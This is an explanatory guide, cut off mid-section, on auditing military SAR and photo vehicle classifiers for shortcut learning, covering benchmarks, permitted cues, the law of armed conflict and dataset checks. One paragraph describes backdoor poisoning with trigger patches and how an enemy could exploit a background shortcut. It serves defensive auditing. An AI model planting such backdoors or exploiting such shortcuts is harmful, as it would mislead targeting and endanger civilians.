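# How to audit military image classifiers for shortcut learning and spurious features

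## What a shortcut is, and what a military image classifier does

A military image classifier is software that identifies the type of object, such as a T-72 tank or a ZIL-131 truck, in an image from a camera, heat sensor or radar. Shortcut learning is a failure in which the classifier identifies objects correctly by relying on something other than the object, such as the ground under the vehicle or the light on the day of the photograph. Ordinary tests often miss it because the test images usually come from the same place and the same few days as the training images. A shortcut audit is a set of checks for this reliance, done before anyone uses the classifier.

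The best-known illustration is a story about tanks. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network (a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples) to pick out photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them. The network did well on photographs the researchers had kept out of training, then failed on a new batch. Eventually somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks had all been taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

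This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back to the early 1990s, traces none of them to an original study, and the versions contradict one another. In the 1992 version by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. In the 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, they were photographed under cloud. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said the cause was two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. The story likely began with a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, asked at a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. He recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had suggested the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say that anyone checked whether he was right.

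The essay's guess is that the talk was about work at the Philco Corporation. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes that work, a two-level statistical procedure for finding targets in aerial photographs. If the guess is right, Fredkin's suspicion was probably wrong, because the Philco group's processing removed absolute brightness. The Army then classified the final reports, so there was no published answer to the rumour.

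Less famous cases are better documented. The essay quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one box at a time, and each box held a single class. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier did surprisingly well because it was using them to tell the classes apart.

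The essay nonetheless argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Modern training pipelines even out brightness and alter the pictures at random, and they usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs, so it would be hard to accidentally produce a network that measured only brightness. This argument is fair for brightness in photographs but applies poorly to radar, where the training pictures come from a handful of flights. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) found that a modern network of this kind still relied on the ground around the vehicle.

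### How developers train and score a classifier

Training starts with images that people have labelled. The network gives each image one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. A training algorithm compares the scores with the label, calculates the size of the error (the loss), and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. It repeats this across thousands of images. Nothing in this procedure directs the network to use turrets or wheels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, says a basic reason shortcuts occur is that the network receives images and labels but no account of what defines each class, so it can use any feature that lowers the loss.

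Developers test the finished network on images it did not train on. Accuracy is the fraction of those images it classifies correctly. A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and it shows which classes the network mistakes for which. For targeting, individual cells can matter more than overall accuracy, because mistaking a bread van for a T-72 tank is a much worse error than mistaking a T-62 tank for one.

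The classifier usually receives a chip, a small image cut from a larger scene. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the general name for software that detects or names military objects in sensor data, and Masarik (2022) gives four steps that underlie all of it: detect, characterize, classify, output. A detector searches the scene for anything that looks like a vehicle, and the software cuts out a chip around it. A further step may estimate which way the vehicle faces. The classifier then names what is in the chip, and the name goes to an analyst, a map, or, in a missile or drone that selects its own targets, the guidance system.

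*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists less collateral damage and fewer attacks on friendly forces among the reasons for wanting automatic target recognition. Those benefits depend on the classifier identifying targets correctly in the place where the weapon is fired. An analyst who sees "T-72" on a screen can't tell from the label whether the network based it on the turret or on the surrounding grass. An ordinary classifier also has to choose from a fixed list, so a network trained on only ten types of military vehicle will label a farm tractor as one of those ten.

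### Photographs, infrared and radar

The ways a classifier can fail depend partly on the sensor. A photograph records reflected light, so it changes with the time of day, the season and the cloud cover. An infrared camera records heat and works at night, but the same truck looks different with its engine running than it does after a cold night in a car park.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft, drone or satellite and combines the echoes into an image of the ground. It works in darkness, through cloud and from much farther away than the other sensors, which is why Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf think it so attractive for military use. They also note that the equipment is expensive, bulky and uses a lot of power, and that its transmissions reveal the radar's position.

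A SAR image has no colour, and its bright spots are mostly metal corners and flat plates that send the radar pulse straight back. A tall object casts a black shadow where the pulse doesn't reach. The grass, soil and trees around a vehicle return a grainy texture that radar engineers call clutter. The image also changes with the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar points. A steeper angle shortens the shadow and makes different parts of the vehicle appear bright. Few people can spot an absurd label on a SAR image at a glance, as they could with a photograph, so a wrong label is more likely to get past the analyst.

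### Shortcuts, spurious features and causal features

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data, but fails when conditions change because it does not use the intended features. Steinmann and colleagues define this formally for a task that predicts a target *t*, here the vehicle's type, from a set *F* of input features. The subset *R* of *F* contains the relevant features, which solve the task as its designers intend. The function *c*(*f*, *t*) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly a feature *f* correlates with the target in the data. Any correlation between *t* and a feature outside *R* is spurious, and the model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

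Which features are relevant depends on what the model is supposed to predict, and this can't be determined from the data alone. If a model is supposed to predict terrain, for example, the grass is relevant and the tank is the distraction. The strength of a correlation also has no bearing on whether it is spurious, because a feature can match the label perfectly across a whole data set and still be the wrong thing to use. For this reason, Steinmann and colleagues disagree with researchers who reserve the word "spurious" for features that do not really predict the target.

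Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from how people gathered the data. Tanks spend more of their time off the road than delivery vans, so a representative collection of pictures will contain that correlation. If a crew photographs every tank on one range and every truck on another, the crew creates a correlation between vehicle and location. The two kinds need different remedies, because collecting pictures in more places can remove the second kind but not the first.

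A causal feature is an image property that the vehicle produces because of its type, such as the length of the hull or the echo from a gun barrel. One way to tell it from a spurious feature is to imagine moving the vehicle. If a tank drives from grass to sand, its barrel will still be in the picture but the grass will not. The link between vehicle and background often comes from a confounder, a common cause of both. If a schedule decides both which vehicle goes out on Tuesday and which field it stands in, vehicle type and field will be correlated in the pictures although neither affects the other. Steinmann and colleagues add that dealing with confounders does not remove every shortcut. For example, a tracked vehicle causes ruts in mud, but a network that relies on the ruts will fail on concrete.

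### How one rule can score 95% and 5%

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of tanks and trucks, and that 95% of the tanks stand on grass and 95% of the trucks on sand, as they did in training. A classifier labels every image with grass "tank" and every image with sand "truck", regardless of the vehicle. In the reversed test, 95% of the tanks stand on sand and 95% of the trucks on grass.

| Vehicle and ground | Share of matching test | Share of reversed test | Answer of the background rule |
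|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on grass | 47.5% | 2.5% | Tank (right) |
| Tank on sand | 2.5% | 47.5% | Truck (wrong) |
| Truck on grass | 2.5% | 47.5% | Tank (wrong) |
| Truck on sand | 47.5% | 2.5% | Truck (right) |
| **Accuracy** | **95%** | **5%** | |

The rule is the same in both columns, and only the mix of pictures differs. If the pairing were broken, with a quarter of the pictures in each row, the rule would score 50%, the same as guessing. Even in the matching test, it labels every truck on grass a tank. Those trucks are only 25 of the 1,000 pictures, so they barely affect the average score, but if they are civilian, they are the pictures that matter most.

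A better learner might make the same mistakes. Suppose the vehicle's appearance gives the right answer 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the ground. When the two cues disagree, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the ground and 9 to 1 in favour of the vehicle, so the best policy on the training data is to follow the ground every time. A network that weighed both cues perfectly would therefore give the same answers as the crude rule in the table, and its accuracy would also drop to 5%. Steinmann and colleagues report that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, as in this example. They also note that very large networks can memorise the few exceptions. Such a network could use the ground for 950 training pictures out of 1,000, memorise the other 50, and get a perfect training score.

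### Failures that look like shortcuts

A classifier can also do badly in the field because it had too few examples and memorised them, which is called overfitting. This is a constant risk with radar because collecting images means flying a radar on an aircraft. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* gives that expense as the likely reason researchers still work with decades-old data. Overfitting usually shows up in an ordinary test as a high score on the training images and a low one on held-out images from the same collection, and more images of the same kind will help. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on a mixed set of 50 vehicle types fell by about the same number of points with each halving of the training set. A classifier that relies on a shortcut passes the ordinary test, and more images from the same collection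 only make the shortcut look more reliable.

Noisy images lower accuracy too, but on every background. In the example above, noise would cause errors for tanks on both grass and sand, whereas the background rule causes errors only in the two mismatched rows. Researchers can measure the effect of noise separately by adding it to clean chips. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe a common version of this test with five noise levels, from a signal ten times as strong as the noise to one a tenth as strong.

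Deliberate deception is harder to separate from shortcut learning. A plywood tank involves no shortcut, since it may fool even a classifier that uses exactly the right features. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a few doctored images to the training data, each with a small mark, such as a coloured patch, and the label the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally until the mark appears, and then gives the attacker's label. A backdoor meets the formal definition of a shortcut, as Steinmann and colleagues point out, and some detection methods may work for both backdoors and accidental shortcuts. An auditor still has reason to treat backdoors separately, because an accidental shortcut tends to leave traces in the collection records, while an attacker will try to leave none. An enemy who discovers an accidental shortcut can also exploit it, for example by parking a tank on sand to hide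 it from the classifier in the table.

### The two radar benchmarks

Armed forces rarely document how their fielded classifiers behave, so most of the public evidence comes from two open collections of SAR chips. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced the older one, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), in the 1990s. Its standard version has ten classes: two tanks, three armoured personnel carriers and fighting vehicles, a scout car, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Chips are typically 128 pixels on a side at a resolution of about one foot, so each covers a square of ground nearly 40 metres across, and the vehicle fills less than half of it. Under the "standard operating condition", the network trains on 3,671 chips at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested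 on 3,203 chips at 15 degrees. Shaya's network scored 99.1%, or about 29 mistakes, and scores near 99% have been normal for years. The test is easy because the two angles are close together and both sets show the same 14 individual vehicles in the same clutter. More than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR, by Liu and colleagues' count.

ATRNet-STAR, from China's National University of Defense Technology, is the intended replacement. Its 40 vehicle types are cars, buses, trucks and special-purpose vehicles, none of them military. A drone-borne radar imaged them at four depression angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees), in two frequency bands, and in five scenes (city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil). Only 11 of the types appear in the woodland and bare-soil scenes. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each one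 twice, in two coordinate systems, and that the public release holds 97,375 distinct chips. Each chip comes with a box marking the vehicle's position, which makes it easy to hide the vehicle or its surroundings. The median box is 45 pixels square, about an eighth of the chip's area.

The standard ATRNet-STAR test splits the chips at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, and the best network in the original paper scored 96.4%. That score may be inflated, because the collection holds four versions of each view that differ only in the polarization of the radar wave, and a random split can put one version in the training set and a nearly identical one in the test set. In one of the benchmark's harder official splits, networks train on sandstone and bare soil and are tested on the other three scenes. The same network scored 19.5% on that split.

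## Stating which image features the classifier may rely on

Before testing a classifier for shortcuts, an auditor needs a written statement of the classifier's purpose and the features it may use. Suppose a heat map, which marks the image regions that most influenced the classifier's answer, highlights a dark strip beside a vehicle. In a photograph, the strip may be a hedge, which has nothing to do with the vehicle's type, but in a radar image it may be the vehicle's shadow, which traces the turret's outline. The auditor can't tell from the heat map alone whether the classifier should have used the strip. A test score doesn't help either, because it counts correct answers regardless of how the classifier reached them.

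In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and fellow engineers at Raytheon, a US arms manufacturer, trained a network to count an aircraft's engines in satellite pictures. They then made heat maps showing which parts of each picture influenced its answer. Some maps highlighted the wings, tail and engines, which the engineers found promising. Others highlighted the edge of the picture, which contained almost no aircraft, or mainly a single wing. Relying on the edge is clearly wrong, but relying on one wing is harder to judge. Most aircraft have the same number of engines on each side, so counting from one wing may be sensible. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, preferably before seeing the map, because afterwards it is tempting to permit whatever the network used.

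Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails on new data. Other reasons were that the feature is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that using it could cause harm (80), and that a person would not use it (53). Some papers gave several reasons. For a vehicle classifier, these criteria can conflict. For example, an echo that bounces between two plates on a hull may be relevant to the task and hold up in every country, even though no human analyst has ever used it.

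Bell and Wang also point out that researchers who want a correlation to generalise rarely specify the conditions it should generalise to. No rule works in every conceivable condition, so the statement of purpose has to specify the conditions that the classifier should handle. For example, it might read: "Identifies the type of a stationary vehicle in a SAR chip, at depression angles from 15 to 45 degrees, on grass, sand or bare soil, and outputs 'unknown' for anything outside its ten classes."

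Training data can't determine which features are relevant, so the list of permitted features has to come from knowledge of the subject, which for a military classifier includes vehicles, radar and the law. Eisenstein (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using a small artificial language in which a feature could correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect the label without correlating with it.

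### Criteria from recognition training

Armies already teach soldiers to identify vehicles by their parts, and auditors can start their list of permitted features with those parts. A recognition card from Australia's Army Battle Lab (2026) lists wheels or tracks, hull, armament and turret. Army Study Guide's *Identify Combat Vehicles*, an unofficial copy of a US Army training task, lists the suspension, the turret, the main gun and the cupola, a small turret-like projection on top for the commander. Both lists cover only the vehicle, not its background. The soldier compares the visible parts with those of known vehicles and eliminates every vehicle that lacks one of them.

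Two competent lists of a vehicle's identifying features can differ. In *Comparison of Potential Critical Feature Sets for Simulator-Based Target Identification Training*, Kottas and Bessemer (1980) compared two lists by US Army researchers covering the same seven tanks. Both described the T-72 as having a domed turret and support rollers, the small wheels that hold up the top of the track. But one placed the turret towards the rear of the hull and the other in the centre, and only one included the extremely long gun. They trained soldiers on one list or the other, using pictures that simulated ranges of 2,000 and 4,000 metres, and 37 soldiers finished the experiment. Both groups improved dramatically, and the difference between them was not significant. An auditor should therefore be slow to fail a network for ignoring one item on a list if it uses others.

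The same experiment shows that whether a classifier should rely on a cue can depend on the viewing conditions. At long range a tank crew can misjudge the distance to a vehicle and therefore its size, so Kottas and Bessemer drew the vehicles in some of the training pictures to different scales to stop soldiers from relying on size. In a SAR image each pixel covers a known patch of ground at any range, so a network can measure the length of a hull and may reasonably use it. Kottas and Bessemer also worried that soldiers would learn cues that work at only one range. That effect was small, but the worry applies equally to a network trained at one depression angle.

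Soldiers identified tanks much more accurately from the side than at an oblique angle, probably because more of the cues are visible from the side. The U.S. Army Research Institute evaluated another course in which terrain hid the hull or the turret. The list should therefore include when each cue is visible and what the classifier may rely on when it isn't. This matters most for radar. A T-72's gun has a 125-millimetre bore, much smaller than the one-foot resolution of an MSTAR chip, and the barrel may appear as a faint line or disappear, depending on which way it points. Someone who understands radar has to work out how a long gun appears in the return signal before an auditor can test for it.

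### Criteria from the law of armed conflict

Recognition training helps identify a vehicle, but it doesn't establish whether anyone may attack it. Article 52 of Additional *Protocol I*, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets a two-part test for that. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian, as Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected objects and property* explains.

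Of the four grounds, a vehicle classifier is mainly relevant to nature, which is what kind of thing the object is. A bridge may qualify by its location. Use is what people are doing with an object now, such as storing shells in a barn, and purpose is what they intend to do with it later. A single picture sometimes shows an object's use, as when a lorry is towing a howitzer, but seldom shows its purpose.

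The label "T-72" therefore identifies the type of tank but doesn't settle whether it is a lawful target. Russia and Ukraine both operate T-72s, so the label doesn't establish which side the tank is on. The tank may be a monument, or a wreck whose destruction would gain nothing. An armoured personnel carrier may be serving as an ambulance, and medical vehicles have special protection. The Protocol provides for a distinctive emblem and for light and radio signals to identify them, but a SAR chip contains no radio signals and is unlikely to show a painted emblem.

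Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. A classifier with a fixed list of military types does roughly the reverse, because it must label even a tractor as one of those types. The decision criteria should therefore require an "unknown" option and labels such as "T-72" rather than "target" or "hostile". They should also name the person who checks ownership, present use and protected status, and the information that person will use.

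### A cue list for a self-propelled gun

A self-propelled gun is an artillery piece mounted on its own motorised chassis. It is easy to confuse with a tank, though its turret is often larger and boxier. The table sorts cues for this class into permitted, forbidden and conditional. The cues apply to SAR chips, except time of day, which applies to photographs and infrared images. The classifier may rely on permitted cues, forbidden cues should not affect its answer, and conditional cues are acceptable only within a stated limit.

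| Cue | Status | Reason | Test and the result to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel | Permitted | It is part of the gun | Hide it in chips where it is visible; the class score should fall more than when an equal patch of ground disappears |
| Turret | Permitted | Its size, shape and position help separate the gun from a tank | Replace it with a tank's turret; the answer should move towards "tank" |
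| Soil and vegetation | Forbidden | They belong to the place | Put the same vehicle on different ground; the answer should stay the same |
| Image border | Forbidden | It comes from the way software cut the chip | Shift the crop by a few pixels and replace the edges; the answer should stay the same |
| Sensor noise | Forbidden | It may identify the flight or the radar | Give every class the same noise; accuracy should not depend on which noise went with which class |
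| Time of day | Forbidden | It reflects the collection schedule | Compare the same vehicle at different hours; the answer should stay the same |
| Radar shadow | Conditional: only at tested depression angles | The vehicle's shape produces it, but the angle changes its length | Remove the shadow and the vehicle's echo separately, then repeat at other angles |
| Tracks in the ground | Conditional: for finding a vehicle, never for naming it | Tractors and bulldozers leave them too | Erase them, then add them beside a civilian truck; neither change should alter the type |
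| Nearby vehicles | Conditional: for an analyst's assessment of a whole unit, never for naming one vehicle | Ambulances and civilian lorries travel with guns | Erase the neighbours, then place them beside a truck; the type should stay the same |

The barrel and turret rows need qualification. A tank also has a barrel, so a network that relied on the barrel alone would make bad mistakes even though the cue is permitted. The hull is a weak cue for this class because some self-propelled guns are built on a tank's hull. A decoy with a convincing wooden gun could also fool a network that uses only permitted cues.

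Some cues, such as a vehicle's shadow, are acceptable only under certain conditions. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle. A gun 2.7 metres tall casts a shadow of about 8.8 metres at 17 degrees and 10.1 metres at 15 degrees, the two angles in the standard MSTAR test, but only 2.7 metres at 45 degrees. A network that had learned to associate long shadows with tall vehicles would pass the standard test and make errors at 45 degrees, though one that had learned the turret's outline might cope better. The shadow also falls on the ground, so an auditor who removes the background has to decide whether to remove the shadow too.

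Developers should write this list with others. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that model developers and intended users should define such stress tests together, since their interests differ. For targeting, the group should also include a military lawyer and a radar analyst. Researchers are still studying what such people expect from an explanation of a classifier's answer. *From transparency to trust* (2026), an outline of a doctoral project on defence software, includes a study of how to reconcile the expectations of different groups.

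### Whether the classifier may use context

Some researchers would call the table's limits on using surroundings too strict. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against dismissing every link between an object and its background as spurious. People use the surroundings to make sense of a blurred or half-hidden object, and networks benefit from them too. The paper cites an experiment on part of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, in which researchers trained one classifier on the objects and another on the backgrounds. The background classifier correctly identified nearly 75% of the pictures that the object classifier got wrong.

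Their own examples show that the context around an object can help or hurt classification. A general-purpose vision model labeled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labeled the whole picture "car" with 80%. It labeled a crop of an apple "apple" with 99% confidence, but labeled the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%.

Other civilian research stresses the drawbacks of relying on context. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that varies the background while keeping the object the same, starts from the observation that context improves detection but also teaches false associations. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. If that holds for vehicles, even a mildly unfamiliar background would reduce accuracy somewhat.

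In war, there are three further objections to letting a classifier rely on an object's surroundings. The surroundings change when an army moves from one theatre to another, so a link between tanks and pine woods may be useless a month later. An opponent can exploit the link by moving a tank into a village or a decoy into a wood. Civilians also share the surroundings, so a classifier that relies on muddy fields and ruts may mistake a farmer's tractor for a military vehicle.

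An analyst may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the ground favours "tank" by 19 to 1, as in the earlier example of tanks on grass, while the vehicle's appearance favours "truck" by 9 to 1. Appearance alone would put the chance of a tank at 10%, and a classifier that combined the two correctly would put it at 68% (odds of 19 to 9). An analyst who doesn't know that this figure already includes the ground may see the grass, reason that tanks are usually found there, and multiply the odds by 19 again, which raises the chance to about 98%. An analyst can legitimately use the surroundings only if the classifier's answer leaves them out or reports their effect separately.

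*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, offers a possible compromise. It accepts that people use context, and calls a spurious feature harmful when that feature alone is enough to trigger a class with no object of that class in the picture. As a minimum test, the auditor can show the classifier an empty field and check that it doesn't report a tank. This test is too lenient for targeting, because a classifier could pass it and still call every truck on grass a tank if the grass affects its output only when a vehicle is present. A stricter rule would require that changing the surroundings never changes the classifier's label for a clearly visible vehicle.

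Using context is easiest to justify when the software is choosing where an analyst should look first, the region resembles the one in the training data, and a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes. Tree lines and fresh ruts are good reasons to search a place. Context is harder to justify when the output is a vehicle type that is passed to a weapon system, especially in a new region or against an enemy who has had time to learn what the software responds to. There, if the vehicle is ambiguous and only the surroundings favour "tank", the classifier should output "unknown" and leave the analyst to interpret the surroundings.

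Janouskova and colleagues offer a way to separate the two kinds of evidence. A detector proposes boxes around objects and gives each box a score *w* for how likely it is to contain a complete object. A classifier then labels each box and the whole image, with confidence *p* for a box and *p*_F for the whole image. The method picks the box with the highest *wp* and uses its label if *wp* is greater than *w*₁*p*_F, where *w*₁ is the highest box score. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole image.

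If the chosen box also has the highest score, the *w* terms cancel and the more confident answer is selected, which gives "car" and "apple" in the two examples. This rule could fail badly with a military shortcut, because a network trained on images where every tank stood on grass may be extremely confident about grass. It would be safer to show the analyst both answers and treat a disagreement as a reason to look again.

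### Classifiers that decide from detected parts

Developers can also build the permitted cues into the classifier itself, so that it first finds named parts and then identifies the vehicle from them. In the clearest published account, *Explainable Part-Based Vehicle Classifier with Spatial Awareness*, Caduff, Zahn and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,779 roadside pictures of civilian traffic into 19 categories such as vans, tankers and car transporters. They trained a detector to find 16 kinds of part, including wheels, truck fronts and tank-shaped loads. Their first version passed the parts to a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions about which parts were present and how they were arranged.

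One false part could send the tree down the wrong branch. The second version therefore checks whether each part is in a plausible place for each category. It scores a group of parts as

*P* = (*s*₁*L*₁ + *s*₂*L*₂ + …) / *n*,

where *s* is the detector's confidence in a part, *L* runs from 0 to 1 according to how well its position fits the category, and *n* is the number of such parts the category should have. Suppose a truck should have four wheels and the detector finds three in the right places, each with confidence 0.9. The score is 2.7 divided by 4, or about 0.68. A phantom wheel on the roof, with the same confidence but an *L* of 0.01, would add only 0.002. A final step gives each part score a weight for each category and adds them up.

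The second version reached 98.6% accuracy, against 98.5% for the tree and 98.3% for an ordinary network. Caduff and colleagues then made the part detector so sensitive that it reported many false parts. The tree's accuracy fell to 92.9%, while the second version stayed at 98.6%, or 98.0% when they also raised the confidence of the doubtful parts. The parts also helped them diagnose mistakes. In one case, the system classified an articulated dump truck as an ordinary articulated truck because the detector had mistaken its tall trough for a box-shaped load. These results are good for roadside cameras but give little idea of how the system would perform on unfamiliar ground, and Caduff and colleagues acknowledge that performance may vary with the environment.

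*Part-aided military vehicle detection* (Henkel, Keilbach and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to military vehicles, which have distinctive external parts but often resemble one another and may be camouflaged. The model detects a vehicle's parts instead of the whole vehicle, and combines what it learned from pictures with existing knowledge about vehicles. It can also classify some vehicles that were not in its training data. This is plausible because a new vehicle is often a new combination of familiar parts, and it would be useful in a war where crews keep modifying their vehicles. Henkel and colleagues report significant improvements over a baseline model, particularly with few training examples. They attribute the gain to generalising from parts to vehicles, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

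They also say that users can verify a classification from the visible parts. This is true only in the sense that an analyst can check whether the barrel in the box is really a barrel. That check doesn't show that the barrel drove the decision. In the traffic classifier, the final stage receives only information about parts, so the detected parts determine the label. But the part detector is a neural network that also receives the surrounding picture. If every howitzer in its training data stood on gravel, it might report "barrel" partly because of the gravel and still draw the box in the right place.

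A detector may also infer one part from another. If it has always found tracks beneath a certain turret, it may report tracks even when long grass hides them. In a system that passes the whole picture to the final stage along with the list of parts, the list may be accurate but have no effect on the answer. To check for both problems, the auditor has to cover the barrel and see whether the detector stops reporting it and the score for "self-propelled gun" falls. The auditor then has to uncover the barrel, change the ground in the picture, and see whether the detector's report and the score stay the same.

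## Checking whether the training data contain a shortcut

A classifier can learn to identify a vehicle by the ground under it only if the type of ground correlates with the type of vehicle in the training images. An auditor can look for such correlations before running the classifier, using the images and the records that came with them.

### How correlations enter a military collection

Collection teams tend to park each vehicle once and image it many times, because moving a tank takes a transporter and a crew, while flying another pass over it takes minutes. Every picture of a vehicle therefore shows the same patch of ground. Liu and colleagues note that MSTAR covers three grasslands but that most of its public images come from one location. Even when all ten classes share a field, a classifier could use the background to tell them apart, because the ground varies within the field. Li,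 Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and water content of the vegetation all affect the radar echo.

They measured how far each vehicle stands out from its surroundings with the signal-to-clutter ratio,

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean pixel value of the vehicle / mean pixel value of the clutter),

in decibels. A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a ratio of about 12. In MSTAR the ratio differs between classes, and the pattern is much the same in the training and test images. Some of that could come from the vehicles, because some types are brighter than others. So Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter alone, giving each chip a ratio drawn at random from between 11 and 14 decibels. The networks then relied on the clutter less, which suggests that its brightness had been one of their cues.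 The larger networks still used its texture.

Sensors can create shortcuts just as sites can. An army can photograph its own tanks with drones whenever it wants, but it has to photograph enemy tanks from whatever satellites or aircraft can get near them. Suppose that of 1,000 pictures of its own tanks, 900 come from drones and 100 from satellites, while 950 of 1,000 pictures of enemy tanks come from satellites. The rule "satellite means enemy" is then right 92.5% of the time, and a network can learn it from differences in the sensors' resolution or noise.

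One public benchmark pairs vehicle type with imaging conditions. Liu and colleagues' mixed set of 50 vehicle types combines the civilian vehicles of ATRNet-STAR with the MSTAR classes, nearly all of which are military. The MSTAR chips have a resolution of 30 centimetres and the others 12 to 15, and every training chip at a depression angle of 17 degrees is from MSTAR. A network could use these differences to separate the two groups without recognising any vehicle, so a test result with no confusion between civilian lorries and the ZIL-131 is weak evidence that the network can tell the vehicles themselves apart.

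Often a single vehicle also represents its whole type. The 14 vehicles in the standard MSTAR selection include three T-72s and three BMP-2s, which leaves one each for the other eight classes. A classifier can then recognize the T-62 class by a dent or a badly stowed fuel drum on its only vehicle as well as by the turret. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), a review of a well-known archive of time-series data, distinguishes two tasks that are often confused in such data sets. Class recognition means naming the type of a subject that was absent from training, so all recordings of one subject must be on the same side of the split. Instance recognition means re-identifying a known subject from a new recording. In 24 of the archive's 128 data sets, the split broke the rule for its task. MSTAR's eight single-vehicle classes cannot meet the rule for class recognition, because putting the only T-62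 in the test set leaves none to train on. The T-72 and BMP-2 classes can, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list a common test that trains on one vehicle of each and tests on others.

The last source of correlation is the split between training and test data. Successive video frames, or radar chips taken one degree apart, are almost identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and their neighbours in the test set. Random splits are common enough to appear in tutorials. One from MathWorks on SAR target classification randomly assigns 80% of its images to training and 10% each to validation and testing.

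### Tabulating the records and training a model on them

The simplest check is to count images by class and by every recorded condition: site, date, sensor, angle and individual vehicle. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf give enough detail to do part of this count for MSTAR.

| Class | Individual vehicles | Chips at 17° | At 15° | At 30° | At 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMP-2 | 3 | 698 | 587 | 0 | 0 |
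| T-72 | 3 | 691 | 582 | 0 | 0 |
| 2S1 howitzer | 1 | 299 | 274 | 288 | 288 |
| BRDM-2 scout car | 1 | 298 | 274 | 287 | 287 |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 299 | 274 | 288 | 303 |
| Five other classes together | 5 | 1,386 | 1,212 | 0 | 0 |

The empty cells matter most because they make the angle a clue to the vehicle's class. At 17 and 15 degrees every class is present, so the angle reveals little. But if a developer added the 30-degree and 45-degree chips to the training set to make the network more robust, the network would learn that a steep view means one of three vehicles. It might then classify a T-72 seen from a steep angle as a howitzer.

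Counting like this handles one or two conditions at a time, but a correlation may lie in a combination, such as one site on one morning. To find it, the auditor trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict the class from the records alone, without images. The auditor must first remove anything that describes the vehicle, because it would reveal the class. If the model scores much better than always guessing the most common class, the auditor can remove one column at a time to find out which ones help predict the class.

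The Chinese-language manual for ATRNet-STAR, *高地·慧眼 ATRNet数据集 STAR 1.0 使用说明* (2025), lists the records for each chip, including the scene, frequency band, polarization, depression angle and the direction from which the radar imaged the vehicle. The records also include the vehicle's number, its dimensions and the box around it, all of which the auditor would have to leave out. If the types are evenly represented, a model that knew only the scene would classify about 3% of the images correctly, against 2.5% for guessing. Scene is an obvious candidate for a shortcut because only 11 of the 40 types appear in the woodland and on the bare soil, but those two scenes supply only about 8.5% of the images.

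That apparently clean result isn't enough to rule out a shortcut, because the label "factory" covers many possible parking places, and the manual's list has no field for the parking place, the date or the flight. Liu and colleagues say they moved vehicles within the scenes, but not often, because of the time and cost. A network may therefore be trained on hundreds of chips showing the same lorry beside the same wall, with the location recorded only as "factory". The auditor should ask the collection team for the missing fields, though they may no longer exist. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* found that 65 of its 128 data sets lacked the information needed to check whether the sources were separate, and according to Shaya, the details of the MSTAR collection that might explain its background correlation aren't public. If the fields are unavailable, the auditor can measure substitutes from the pixels,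 such as the average brightness of the clutter and the noise level, and add them to the table.

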